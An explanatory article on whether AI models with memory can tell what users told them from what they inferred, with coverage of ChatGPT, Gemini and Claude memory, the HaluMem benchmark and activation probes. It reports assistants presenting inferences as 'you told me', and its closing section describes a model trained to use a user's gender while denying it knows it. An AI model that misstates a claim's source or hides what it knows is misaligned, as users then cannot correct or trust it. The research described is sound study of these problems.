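# Whether language models can tell what they remember about a user from what they infer

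## Where a statement about a user can come from

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write new text. ChatGPT has had a memory since 2024, and other assistants now have one too. Software around the model saves notes about each user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. When an assistant with memory makes a statement about its user, it often indicates the source with a phrase such as "you mentioned" or "as you told me". The provenance of a statement is its source and the process that produced it. Few researchers have directly tested whether a language model can identify the provenance of its own statements about a user and report it truthfully. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related abilities.

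In an invented example, a user asks an assistant in March for a vegetarian restaurant for dinner with their sister. The system stores a memory record, a piece of text about the user, that reads "User is vegetarian". In June, in a new conversation about cooking, the assistant's reply begins "since you told me you are vegetarian". The user never said this. Perhaps the sister is the vegetarian, or perhaps neither is and they like the food.

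### Five origins

The same sentence in June could have come about in at least five ways.

| Origin | What would have happened | Is "you told me" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Said in the current conversation | The user writes "I'm vegetarian" in June, a few lines above the reply | Yes |
| Record of a statement | The user writes "I'm vegetarian" in March, and the system stores "User is vegetarian" | Yes |
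| Stored inference | The user asks for a vegetarian restaurant in March, and the system stores "User is vegetarian" | No |
| Inference made now | No record mentions diet, but in June the user asks for three lentil recipes and the model draws a conclusion | No |
| Invention | Nothing in the records or the conversation bears on diet | No |

Deployed systems store inferences about users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". The researchers had GPT-4o grade how well each user's history supported each entry. It graded 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low grades are probably too harsh, because GPT-4o could not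 see files that users had uploaded.

A statement can be both retrieved and inferred, because "retrieved" describes how a claim reached the reply and "inferred" describes how the claim first arose. The June statement is both, since the system retrieved a record in June whose content a model had inferred in March. "I have a note that you are vegetarian" would have been true, but "you told me" was false.

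*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory" for facts that a system extracts from what a user wrote, and "inference" for conclusions that it draws from those facts. By these definitions, "asked for a vegetarian restaurant" is a memory and "is vegetarian" is an inference. The system in the example stored the inference as if it were a memory.

Provenance is also separate from how well the evidence supports a claim and from whether the claim is true. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) sorts claims about users into grounded, reasonable, stereotyped and fabricated, according to how far the user's own words support them. A claim those words don't support counts as stereotyped or fabricated even if it matches the user's real profile. In the example, "you told me" would be false even if the user is vegetarian.

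How much the March request reveals is a matter of probability. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, a memory system for assistants, treat each request as evidence about a hidden state of the user and describe the update with Bayes' rule:

belief after the request ∝ P(request | state of the user) × belief before the request

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one user in ten is vegetarian, and that vegetarians make such a request with probability 0.5 and everyone else with probability 0.05. The request then raises the probability that this user is vegetarian from 10% to about 53%. Dinner with the sister is another possible explanation for the request. If it raises the probability for everyone else to 0.1, the result drops to about 36%. A guess with that probability may be good enough for choosing a recipe, but the record "User is vegetarian" leaves the probability out. HabitusMem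 writes the evidence for a claim, and the situations in which the claim applies, next to the claim, though it does not compute such probabilities. One of its illustrations limits a vegetarian preference to meals with a partner.

Something an assistant has inferred about a user can also become something the user has told it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) points out that an assistant's replies may reflect what it has inferred, and that the user's answers may then confirm or correct the inference. If the user replies "yes, I am", the assistant can truthfully say "you told me" from then on, but it can't if the user merely lets the remark pass.

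To correct an error, a user has to know where it is, because a wrong record will keep coming up until someone removes it. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory saved from that chat, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories, some participants wanted the wrong ones corrected or removed. They could hardly have asked for this if the assistant had presented each guess as something they had said.

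### What the model reads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each reply, the software around the model puts everything the model will read into one sequence of tokens, called the context. The context contains the developer's instructions, memory records, the conversation so far and the user's newest message. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. This repeats until the reply is complete.

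Special markers show where a message starts and whether the developer, the user or the assistant sent it, but not where a sentence inside the message originally came from. "User is vegetarian" consists of the same tokens whether the user said it or a model guessed it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when memory is kept as plain text, the model therefore has to work out where a record came from as it answers. The paper borrows the term "source monitoring" from psychology, where it means judging the origin of a memory.

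Records enter the context by several routes. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that the first version of ChatGPT's memory let the model write notes with a tool named "bio", and the software placed the saved notes in the context of every later conversation. A later version added a summary of past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) cites another researcher's finding that the software inserts this summary at the start of each new chat. Willison found that Claude instead consults earlier conversations through tool calls that the user can see. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes a background process that goes through many chats and updates ChatGPT's memory without being asked to remember anything. Its example of a preference that ChatGPT should follow is "I'm vegetarian", which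 is an easy case because the user states it plainly.

Willison's post describes a real case like the June reply. Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume, and the resulting picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When Willison asked why, ChatGPT answered in part that "you've mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before". This is consistent with the summary in Willison's context, which placed the user in Half Moon Bay and stated that the user had explicitly referred to the town several times. But Willison needed a special prompt to see the summary, and a model had written its remark about explicit references.

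Many memory systems select records with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) calls the "workhorse" of most such systems. The software searches a store for documents or records that match the user's request, by meaning or by shared words, and adds the best matches to the context before the model answers. Because the search ranks records by relevance, a question about cooking will bring up "User is vegetarian" regardless of where that statement came from.

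The other source of a reply is trained knowledge, which is what the model can produce from its weights alone. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. A single answer can draw on both trained knowledge and context. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a model called nanochat received the document that contained the answer to each question, but it still did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in its training text. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) separately estimates the influence of trained knowledge, user assertions and document assertions. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, trained knowledge accounted for 44% of the influence on average.

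A model's weights normally contain nothing about a private person's diet, but they do contain generalisations, such as that people who ask for vegetarian restaurants are often vegetarian. An inference about a user combines a cue in the context with a generalisation from the weights. This limits what many experiments can show about memory, because they test whether an answer came from the context or from trained knowledge. A record that a user is vegetarian is in the context whether the user or a model wrote it, so tracing an answer to the context does not show which of them did.

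### Activations and probes

As a language model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it as well as the token itself, so "Paris" has different activations after a sentence about France than after one about snow. Activations can therefore carry information about how an answer arose that is not in the answer's words.

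Researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier, to look for information about a statement's source in a model's activations. They run the model on examples whose source they already know, such as replies drawn from a document and replies drawn from trained knowledge, and save the activations. The probe multiplies each activation in a list x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives the score w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the label. Researchers choose w and b so that the probe labels as many of these examples correctly as possible, then test it on new examples.

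A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) makes the same point about steering, where researchers push the activations along a chosen direction and watch the answer change. Successful steering doesn't show that the unedited model relies on that direction. The directions also transfer poorly between tasks. A direction learned on the task being tested closed 57% of the measured gap in source choice, while one learned on another task closed 9%. A probe that works on questions about capital cities may fail on claims about users.

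### Three meanings of "can distinguish"

"The model can distinguish what you said from what it guessed" may mean that a probe can read the origin of a statement from the model's activations. In the example, the June activations depend only on the weights and the June context. Suppose that one user stated a diet in March and another only asked for a restaurant, but the system's records dropped that difference and the two June contexts are identical, token for token. The activations are then identical too, so no probe can distinguish the two users. A probe has a better chance of distinguishing a stored record from an inference made on the spot, because those contexts differ. It also has a better chance if the system supplies the March conversation along with the record.

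The phrase may instead mean that the model correctly reports where a statement came from, and bases that report on information about its origin. The second condition matters because a model can be right by always giving the same answer. An assistant that labeled every entry in Dash and colleagues' collection "you told me" would be right about three times in four without distinguishing one origin from another.

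*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence for the causal condition. Four models answered factual questions placed below a one-sentence document, then named the source of each answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document states that fact or describes snow on the hills, but it names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. The team then copied the model's saved internal state for the question and answer from one run into the other, without changing any of the text. The reported source switched in every eligible run. The report therefore depended on internal state left over from answering, and rereading the document could not explain the switch. The experiment does not measure how often such reports are right, because the team kept only runs in which the model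 had answered and reported as expected. It also does not show whether the internal state reflects actual use of the document or only the presence of a document containing the answer.

A model's reports can be sensitive to an internal event without identifying its source. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) describes models that pass internal states to each other without using text. The experimenters asked a Qwen model whether another participant's memory had entered its own. It answered yes in 1.1% of cases when no memory was linked, 96.1% when its partner's memory was linked, and 93.9% when a copy of its own memory was linked. Its answers depended strongly on whether a memory had been linked, but barely distinguished its partner's memory from its own.

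Finally, the phrase may describe the whole system, if the software around the model records where each statement came from. Zhu and Wu label every item in their store with its origin, such as "dialogue", "document" or "inferred", and attach the time of writing and a pointer to the evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls the provenance of memories underdeveloped and recommends trusting a user's statement, a tool's output and a model's own reflection to different degrees.

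The accuracy of a label depends on the process that assigns it. If a model misreads the restaurant request as a statement about diet, it may well label the record "dialogue". The pointer is then more useful than the label, since it lets someone open the March message and check. ChatGPT now lists sources below some replies, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response. The label also has to be in the model's context to affect what the model writes. Otherwise, the reply in June could still begin "since you told me" even if the database held the correct entry, "inferred from a restaurant request".

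## How conversations become stored memories

An assistant's software writes records about a user long before a model repeats them, and the model often has no other source. ChatGPT is a well-documented example. OpenAI has rebuilt its memory twice since 2024, and each rebuild has moved more of the writing into the background, where the user does not see it.

### From saved notes to background summaries

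OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. The first version kept a list of short notes, which OpenAI calls saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, and mostly after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". But OpenAI also told users in its first announcement that they could let ChatGPT "pick up details itself", so from the start the list could include details the model had selected. The notes had no link to the conversations they came from, but from September 2024 ChatGPT showed a notice when it saved a note, so users could catch a mistake while the conversation was still open.

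The name "saved memory" doesn't indicate whether the user stated the information. In April 2025 OpenAI described saved memories as things "you've asked it to remember", but its current help page also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. A single request can be enough to create a lasting belief. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since remembered that the reporter doesn't care for lentils. That may be true, but the reporter didn't say so in the request, and someone might leave lentils out of one meal plan because they ate them all last week.

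In April 2025 OpenAI added dreaming, the background process that updates ChatGPT's memory from past chats. OpenAI called the results "insights" at the time. This first version only supplemented the saved memories. The 2026 version is meant to work on its own, though users can switch back to the old list of saved memories where OpenAI offers that option.

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by three goals: carrying useful facts into later chats, following the user's preferences, and staying correct as time passes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, between 2025 and 2026 the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, the score for preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. None of the three goals concerns where a fact came from. For example, one OpenAI test checks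 whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. A system could pass that test every time even if it presented all its guesses about users as things they had told it.

### How the background process writes a summary

OpenAI describes dreaming only in outline. Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, adds details from a year spent reverse engineering the memory of several assistants. These are observations of the products from outside, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. Together the two accounts suggest the following steps:

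1. Chats accumulate in the user's history, where each message is still marked as the user's or the assistant's.
2. Every few days, a process goes through the new chats and extracts what looks useful.
3. A model merges this material into an existing profile of the user. Khemani's profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens of dense notes.
4. The software places the profile in the context of every new conversation.
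5. Since June 2026, a model also writes a summary of the profile for the user to read in the settings.

The text the user can inspect is therefore a summary of a summary, and it may differ from what ChatGPT reads. OpenAI's help page says this text may leave out details, including some from sources ChatGPT does not display individually.

At the first step, the history contains the user's exact words, so anyone could check whether the user stated a diet or only asked for a restaurant. That difference can disappear in the third step, when a model turns many pages of conversation into a few lines. For example, the model might write "doesn't care for lentils", which describes the person, instead of "asked for a meal plan without lentils", which describes what happened. The description of the person is shorter and more useful for planning the next meal, so a process meant to produce short, useful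 notes may favor it.

Khemani's profile contained a clearer error. It listed travel to both Thailand and Turkey in overlapping periods of 2025, based on conversations in which he had only been choosing between them. He went to Thailand and has never been to Turkey. He and his partner had made the decision in person, so ChatGPT had no record of it. The profile did not change even though he had connected an email account that held the Thai flight and hotel bookings. The overlapping dates might have prompted a question about which trip had taken place, but the profile listed both.

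OpenAI presents a similar rewriting as an improvement. When the date of a trip has passed, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The user stated the plan, but the new memory is inferred from the plan and the calendar, and it is false if the user cancelled. It is still a better guess than leaving the outdated memory in place, which was a common fault of the saved memories. When Khemani gave the talk in San Francisco, his old list still recorded him as on his way to Bengaluru. But keeping a memory up to date requires drawing conclusions the user never stated, so a system that does it well will store more inferences.

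The background process can also treat the assistant's own words as evidence about the user. Khemani describes a loop in which the profile shapes new conversations, which the process then reads. Suppose ChatGPT writes "since you told me you are vegetarian" and the user ignores the remark. The remark stays in the chat history, and the next pass may count it as evidence for the record that prompted it.

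### What one summary contained

Willison's profile from May 2025 shows what such a process wrote for one heavy user. His prompt asked ChatGPT to print the full text under four headings: response preferences, highlights of past topics, "helpful user insights" and interaction metadata. The output is the model's copy of its context, so it may contain small errors, but it is long and specific.

Some entries include the evidence behind them. The profile calls Willison "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans" and cites many conversations about pelican migration, pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios between June and October 2024. A reader can therefore see that the birdwatching claim is an inference, and that pelican jokes are weak evidence for it. An entry on cooking likewise lists a sauce and a cactus-fruit syrup from the chats.

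Other statements generalise beyond what a person would say about themselves. According to the profile, the user "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone" and "exhibits strong technical expertise". Willison probably never typed either statement. Both are a model's judgements of his character and ability, written in the same grammatical form as facts such as where he lives.

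The metadata, which appears to come mostly from the software's own measurements, contains the most careful wording in the profile. It gives the user's country and adds that this may be wrong if the user has a VPN, a service that can disguise a device's location. It also records that the user "hasn't indicated what they prefer to be called" and then gives the name on the account, which separates what the user said from what the system found elsewhere. The format could therefore include where a claim came from, but the process recorded this for only some claims.

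Willison also ran into the opposite confusion, where an answer that looked like a deduction might have been a memory. After asking the model o3 to guess where a photograph was taken, Willison realised that o3 could have learned the town from earlier chats, and had to repeat the experiment from scratch.

### The sources list

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model, introduced "memory sources" for all ChatGPT models. Below a personalised reply, the user can open a partial list of the items that contributed to it: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or connected emails. Depending on the item, the user can correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant.

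The list is incomplete by design and may show some of the most relevant past chats but omit others that ChatGPT searched and used. The technology news outlet VentureBeat described it as the model's own account of events, separate from companies' logs of what their software retrieved, and warned that the two could disagree. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how ChatGPT compiles the list, so it is unclear whether a model or the software writes it.

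Even with a complete and accurate list, users couldn't tell where many claims came from. If the item is a past chat, the user can open it, find the restaurant request, and see that nobody stated a diet. But if it is a saved memory, the user finds only "User is vegetarian", the same sentence that the reply relied on, with no indication of whether the user or a model came up with the claim.

In a sample reply from OpenAI to a request for a new tea place, GPT-5.5 Instant begins by saying that the user goes to Asha Tea House "pretty often" and seems to prefer lighter Taiwanese teas to sugary ones. The word "seem" marks the preference as a guess. The remark about Asha has no such hedge, though the user could have said it or the model could have inferred it from several mentions of the shop. Another sample reply, a trip plan in the announcement of the 2026 dreaming system, groups the user's needs,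 tastes and dislikes together as "known constraints".

### What Google and Anthropic document

Google's Gemini assistant labels saved information and earlier conversations separately. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, replies that use saved information usually carry the label "Your saved info". Users enter this information in the settings or ask Gemini to remember it, and one of Google's examples is "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Replies that draw on earlier conversations carry the label "Previous chats", according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. The first label comes close to showing where a piece of information came from, because it covers things the user chose to save. The second covers anything in a chat, including a hint that Gemini has only just drawn a conclusion from. Google warns that Gemini may display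 either label incorrectly.

Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users*, reports that users can also follow up a reply by asking Gemini, "Did you use any info from past chats". A correct answer would tell them whether Gemini used a past chat, but not whether they had stated the fact in it. The answer is also a model's report about its own reply, so a "no" could be wrong, just as a label could.

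*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Google Search data, with permission, as well as their chats. Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and if it doesn't, the user can ask. Woodward, a Google vice president, notes that hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course could lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user might go only because their son plays. Gemini could then cite the photographs accurately and still be wrong about the user.

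*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists further errors that Google is working on. Gemini may read a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets as a sign of the user's taste, even though the tickets were a present for a brother. It often treats a confirmation email as proof that someone attended an event or kept a purchase. It may also miss a correction and recommend a steakhouse a week after the user says "I don't usually eat steak." The user stated that preference directly, but Google does not say whether Gemini relied on an older inference instead or on no stored information at all.

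Anthropic's assistant Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours, much as dreaming does, but a newer system saves individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's 2026 announcement of the newer system, describes each topic as a short file that users can read, edit and delete. Users see the stored memory itself rather than a second summary of it, an advantage over the ChatGPT view that Khemani describes.

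Claude shows its searches of past chats and links to the chats it refers to, so users can compare its claims with the original words. According to the help page, users can read and edit stored topics, but the page doesn't mention a link to the sentence behind each claim. In the older system, deleting a conversation removed its contents from the summary. In the newer one, memories from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them separately, so a claim can remain after the only evidence for it is gone.

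The distinction between what a user said and what an assistant inferred can also be lost when memories move between products. Anthropic offers users a prompt to paste into another assistant, which then lists what it has stored so that the user can copy the list into Claude. In the prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic asks for the user's words "verbatim where possible" and the date of each entry. But it also asks for stored memories and "any context you've learned about me" in a single list, with no field for how the assistant learned each item. Claude could therefore receive an old guess from ChatGPT with nothing to mark it as a guess.

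### Instructions about mentioning memory

Instructions that users rarely see partly determine whether an assistant says "you told me", "I have a note" or nothing at all. Anthropic publishes Claude's core instructions but not the full text. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published version, Claude answered that its context contained further blocks, including notes on the memory system and the tools for past chats. Willison concluded that crucial portions remained unpublished.

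In *Memory don't work*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user posted an unconfirmed text copied from ChatGPT. It was a prompt with an introduction that began, "The user provided the following information about themselves", with an instruction to acknowledge the user's profile only when a request was directly related to it. If a model-written profile ever followed that sentence, the prompt would attribute to the user things they had not said. But the text may have introduced custom instructions, which users write themselves, and then the sentence would be true.

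LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, a published prompt from a company that makes tools for building AI agents, is more cautious. It warns the model that stored memory may be outdated, incorrect or written by someone other than the current user, and tells it to prefer the user's message when the two disagree. This helps when the user mentions a roast chicken, but not when the user says nothing about diet, because the warning applies equally to every record and doesn't identify which ones are guesses.

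### Testing each stage separately

Companies' examples of errors do not show how often they occur. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, measures errors at three stages. Earlier tests mostly gave a memory system a long history and scored its answers to questions at the end. A wrong answer could mean that the system had stored something false, failed to update an old record, or had the right record and answered badly. HaluMem checks the stored records after each session, which separates these failures.

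The team needed conversations for which it knew every correct memory, so it invented the users. It gave each one a profile, a career, health changes and shifting tastes. It then turned these into a sequence of events and generated conversations in which the user mentions them. The smaller dataset, HaluMem-Medium, has 20 users, about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 correct memories and 3,467 questions. HaluMem-Long adds irrelevant conversation to bring each user's history to about a million tokens. Eight people checked 700 of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the content correct.

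One part of the test bears directly on the loop that Khemani describes. The team planted false statements about the user in the assistant's messages, and the simulated user did not confirm them. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user thanks it and speaks of Linda and Joseph, yet the memory system stores Mark. A good system should leave such claims out. HaluMem calls the share it leaves out False Memory Resistance:

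resistance = planted claims left out ÷ all planted claims

Chen and colleagues tested products that developers use to add memory to their own assistants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both answered the questions and graded the results. The table gives the scores on HaluMem-Medium, with resistance converted to show how many of the planted claims each system stored.

| System | Correct memories stored | Planted claims stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
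|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | 47.3% | 55.5% |

The first two columns matter most for provenance. Four of the five systems with scores stored the assistant's planted, unconfirmed claims at least as often as they stored correct memories. Memobase had the highest resistance score, about 81%, but it stored very little of anything. Only MemOS stored correct memories clearly more often than planted claims, and it still stored more than half of the planted claims. The comparison is rough, because a correct memory counts only if the system stored it accurately, which may be a stricter standard than the one for planted claims. Even so, the results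 give little evidence that most of these systems separated what the user had established from what only the assistant had said.

With more conversation, the systems that store the most stored more of the planted claims. On HaluMem-Long, MemOS stored 71% of these claims and Supermemory 63%. The accuracy of everything MemOS stored also fell, from 60% to 44%. Mem0, by contrast, stored almost nothing, including only 3% of the correct memories.

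Errors at the first stage limit performance at later stages. A system that never stored a user's old job cannot replace it with the new one, which is why most systems missed more than half of the required updates. MemOS, which stored the most correct memories, also did best on updates and questions. Some of the authors work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which is a reason to want outside replication. However, the paper also reports a result unfavorable to MemOS, its weak resistance score.

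Missing and false memories affect the final answer differently. When Mem0 stored far fewer correct memories on the long dataset, the share of questions it left unanswered for lack of a memory rose from 28% to 55%, while the share it answered with false or invented content stayed below 20%. The missing memories mostly led to no answer, whereas a model can repeat a false memory even when it reads its context correctly.

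HaluMem measures only part of the problem in the vegetarian example. Its planted claims are false, so it does not test how a system handles a guess that happens to be true. It checks the content of a record but not whether the record shows who supplied that content. Its scores come from late-2025 products and from GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. The benchmark did not cover ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so its scores cannot be applied to them.

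### Why a later model cannot look inward for the answer

Researchers call a model's statement about its own processing an introspective report if that processing, and not just the visible text, causes it. Such a report might reveal something about a guess the model is making at that moment. But even a very self-aware model could not use one to tell which of its stored memories are inferences, because those guesses took place in another run.

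In the vegetarian example, a model read the restaurant request in March and wrote the record. Any sign that it was guessing would have been in the activations of that run, which the system did not keep. The reply in June comes from a new run. Perfect introspection in June could show that the claim came from a record, but not how the record came about, because that happened in the March run.

Using the same model to write and read a memory would not help, because its weights do not change between conversations. In practice, the model that reads a memory may not be the one that wrote it, as when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026.

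The two users with identical June contexts, whom no probe could tell apart, show the limit exactly. Let q be the probability that the model says "you told me", which is the same for both. The model is then right with probability q about the user who stated a diet and 1 − q about the one who only asked for a restaurant, which gives an average of

(q + (1 − q)) ÷ 2 = 1/2

No value of q does better than a coin toss. A model's honest answer could be that it has a note but cannot identify the note's source.

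The argument applies only where the record no longer shows the difference at all. A record that reads "seems to prefer vegetarian food" still contains a clue that a model can read. ChatGPT and Claude can also search past chats, so a model might find the March conversation and see that the user asked only for a restaurant. That would be new research into the evidence, and it works only while the chat exists. If the user has deleted the chat but the memory remains, the model has only "User is vegetarian" to read.

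## What models infer about users without being told

A guess made during the current conversation should be easier to report truthfully than one stored months earlier, because the cue is still in the context and the model can compare the guess with what the user wrote.

### From a cue to a guess

Besides topics, a model can use the places a user mentions and the user's writing style as cues to who the user is. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, which makes sense only if it assumed that the user is French or something similar, though it never says so. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have answered as if to someone in Japan.

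*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "user model" to mean all the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. Implicit personalization means adapting answers to such inferences. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) looks for it in ChatGPT's responses to users whose political views the model might guess.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured how much a model can infer from ordinary online writing. They labeled eight attributes by hand for 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments in all. Nine models then guessed the attributes from each person's comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It scored 97.8% on sex, 86.2% on location, 78.3% on age, 67.8% on education and 62.5% on income. In an example modeled on the real comments, someone complains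 about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne and explained that this traffic maneuver is particularly common there.

The labels were the researchers' own judgments, since they had no answers from the Reddit users. They had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and some people stated theirs outright, so the overall score counts both details the model read and details it inferred. Another test partly separates the two. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer, which deleted places, ages, jobs and other direct mentions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest. It still got the location right about 55% of the time, using slang and other clues the tool left in. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures probably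 understate what they can infer.

In Staab's experiment, the prompt asked for guesses and reasons, so the results were openly guesses. That may no longer be clear once a guess is stored. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of the demographic guesses that models make from a question alone, warns that once a model writes such a guess down, other software may log it and build a profile the user cannot inspect or correct.

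### Finding the guess in the activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read an open-source chatbot's guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its activations. A panel beside the chat displayed these guesses as the conversation went on. When users changed a value, the software shifted the activations in the corresponding direction, which changed the chatbot's replies.

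A model's guess about a user can change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post about the small model Llama-3.2 3B, reports that the age group encoded in the model's activations usually changed within about one turn after a new user took over the conversation. When the text announced the switch, the encoded age group changed at once.

Researchers often get labeled examples for such probes by planting a cue about the user in the prompt. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these probes also work without planted cues. They put a cue at the start of each of 15,000 short prompts and trained probes to recover the attribute. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 when predicting the model's own beliefs about the user in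 conversations without planted cues.

This result bears on whether a model's activations distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. If stated and inferred attributes produced the same activation patterns, a probe trained on statements should detect both. But the two sets of text also differed in length, style and how the team obtained the correct answers, and some of the planted cues may have been stereotypes instead of plain statements. Holmov and colleagues did not run a proper test, which would train a probe to distinguish matched conversations in which the user states an attribute from those in which the user only hints at it.

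Their own method starts from the model's beliefs, whether or not these are true:

1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, continent, income and political orientation. The team averages the answers over several wordings and orders of the options.
2. A learned matrix A compresses the activations h from the end of the conversation, before any question, into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
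3. A second copy of the model sees the question but not the conversation. A learned matrix B turns v into a vector Bv, which the software adds to this copy's activations.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first.

The second copy has no other information about the conversation, so whatever it gets right must have come through the 128 numbers. Editing them also changes the model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing them toward another value of an attribute, for example from male to female, flipped 78% of answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. But the same edits also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes.

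The method also showed what these models assume by default. The list averaged over all the conversations decoded to a European man with a middle income, no politics, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably influenced this result. An assistant that told a user "you mentioned you live in Europe" because of such a default would be making that up.

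### How guesses change answers

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether such guesses affect replies by comparing conversations that differed only in their cues. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a neutral version and others that hinted at a particular race, gender or age group without naming it. The hints included a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" and a question about playground games. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films.

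In five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, between four and seven of the nine kinds of cue significantly changed the film recommendations, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed them in every model, but cues associated with White users did so in none, which fits the idea that the models already assume a user similar to a White user.

For each pair of conversations, Yan and colleagues then measured how far the cues had moved the activations:

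signal = size of (activations with cues − activations without cues) ÷ size of activations for the request alone

The researchers took activations from the layers that mattered most for the recommendation. The signal in these activations tended to be large when the recommended films changed a lot. The correlation reached 0.87 in one case and was weak where the recommendations barely changed. In the three smaller models, the researchers also removed the direction associated with a cue while the model was writing, and this often reduced the cue's influence. It worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased the stereotyping. They could remove one cue's influence without disturbing another's only for some models and attributes.

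The film experiment therefore gives better evidence than a probe alone that something inferred about the user affects the answer. It doesn't establish that the model forms a belief from the cue, such as "this user is a child", because a mention of playground games could shift the recommendations toward children's films without that belief. This matters for honesty because a model that only followed an association might have no assumption to report.

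### Whether models admit their guesses

A model can use a fact about its user while denying that it has that fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to do this. They trained it on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health, with answers that suited a user of one gender. One version learned to answer as if every user were a woman, and another as if every user were a man. Further examples taught both versions to deny knowing the user's gender.

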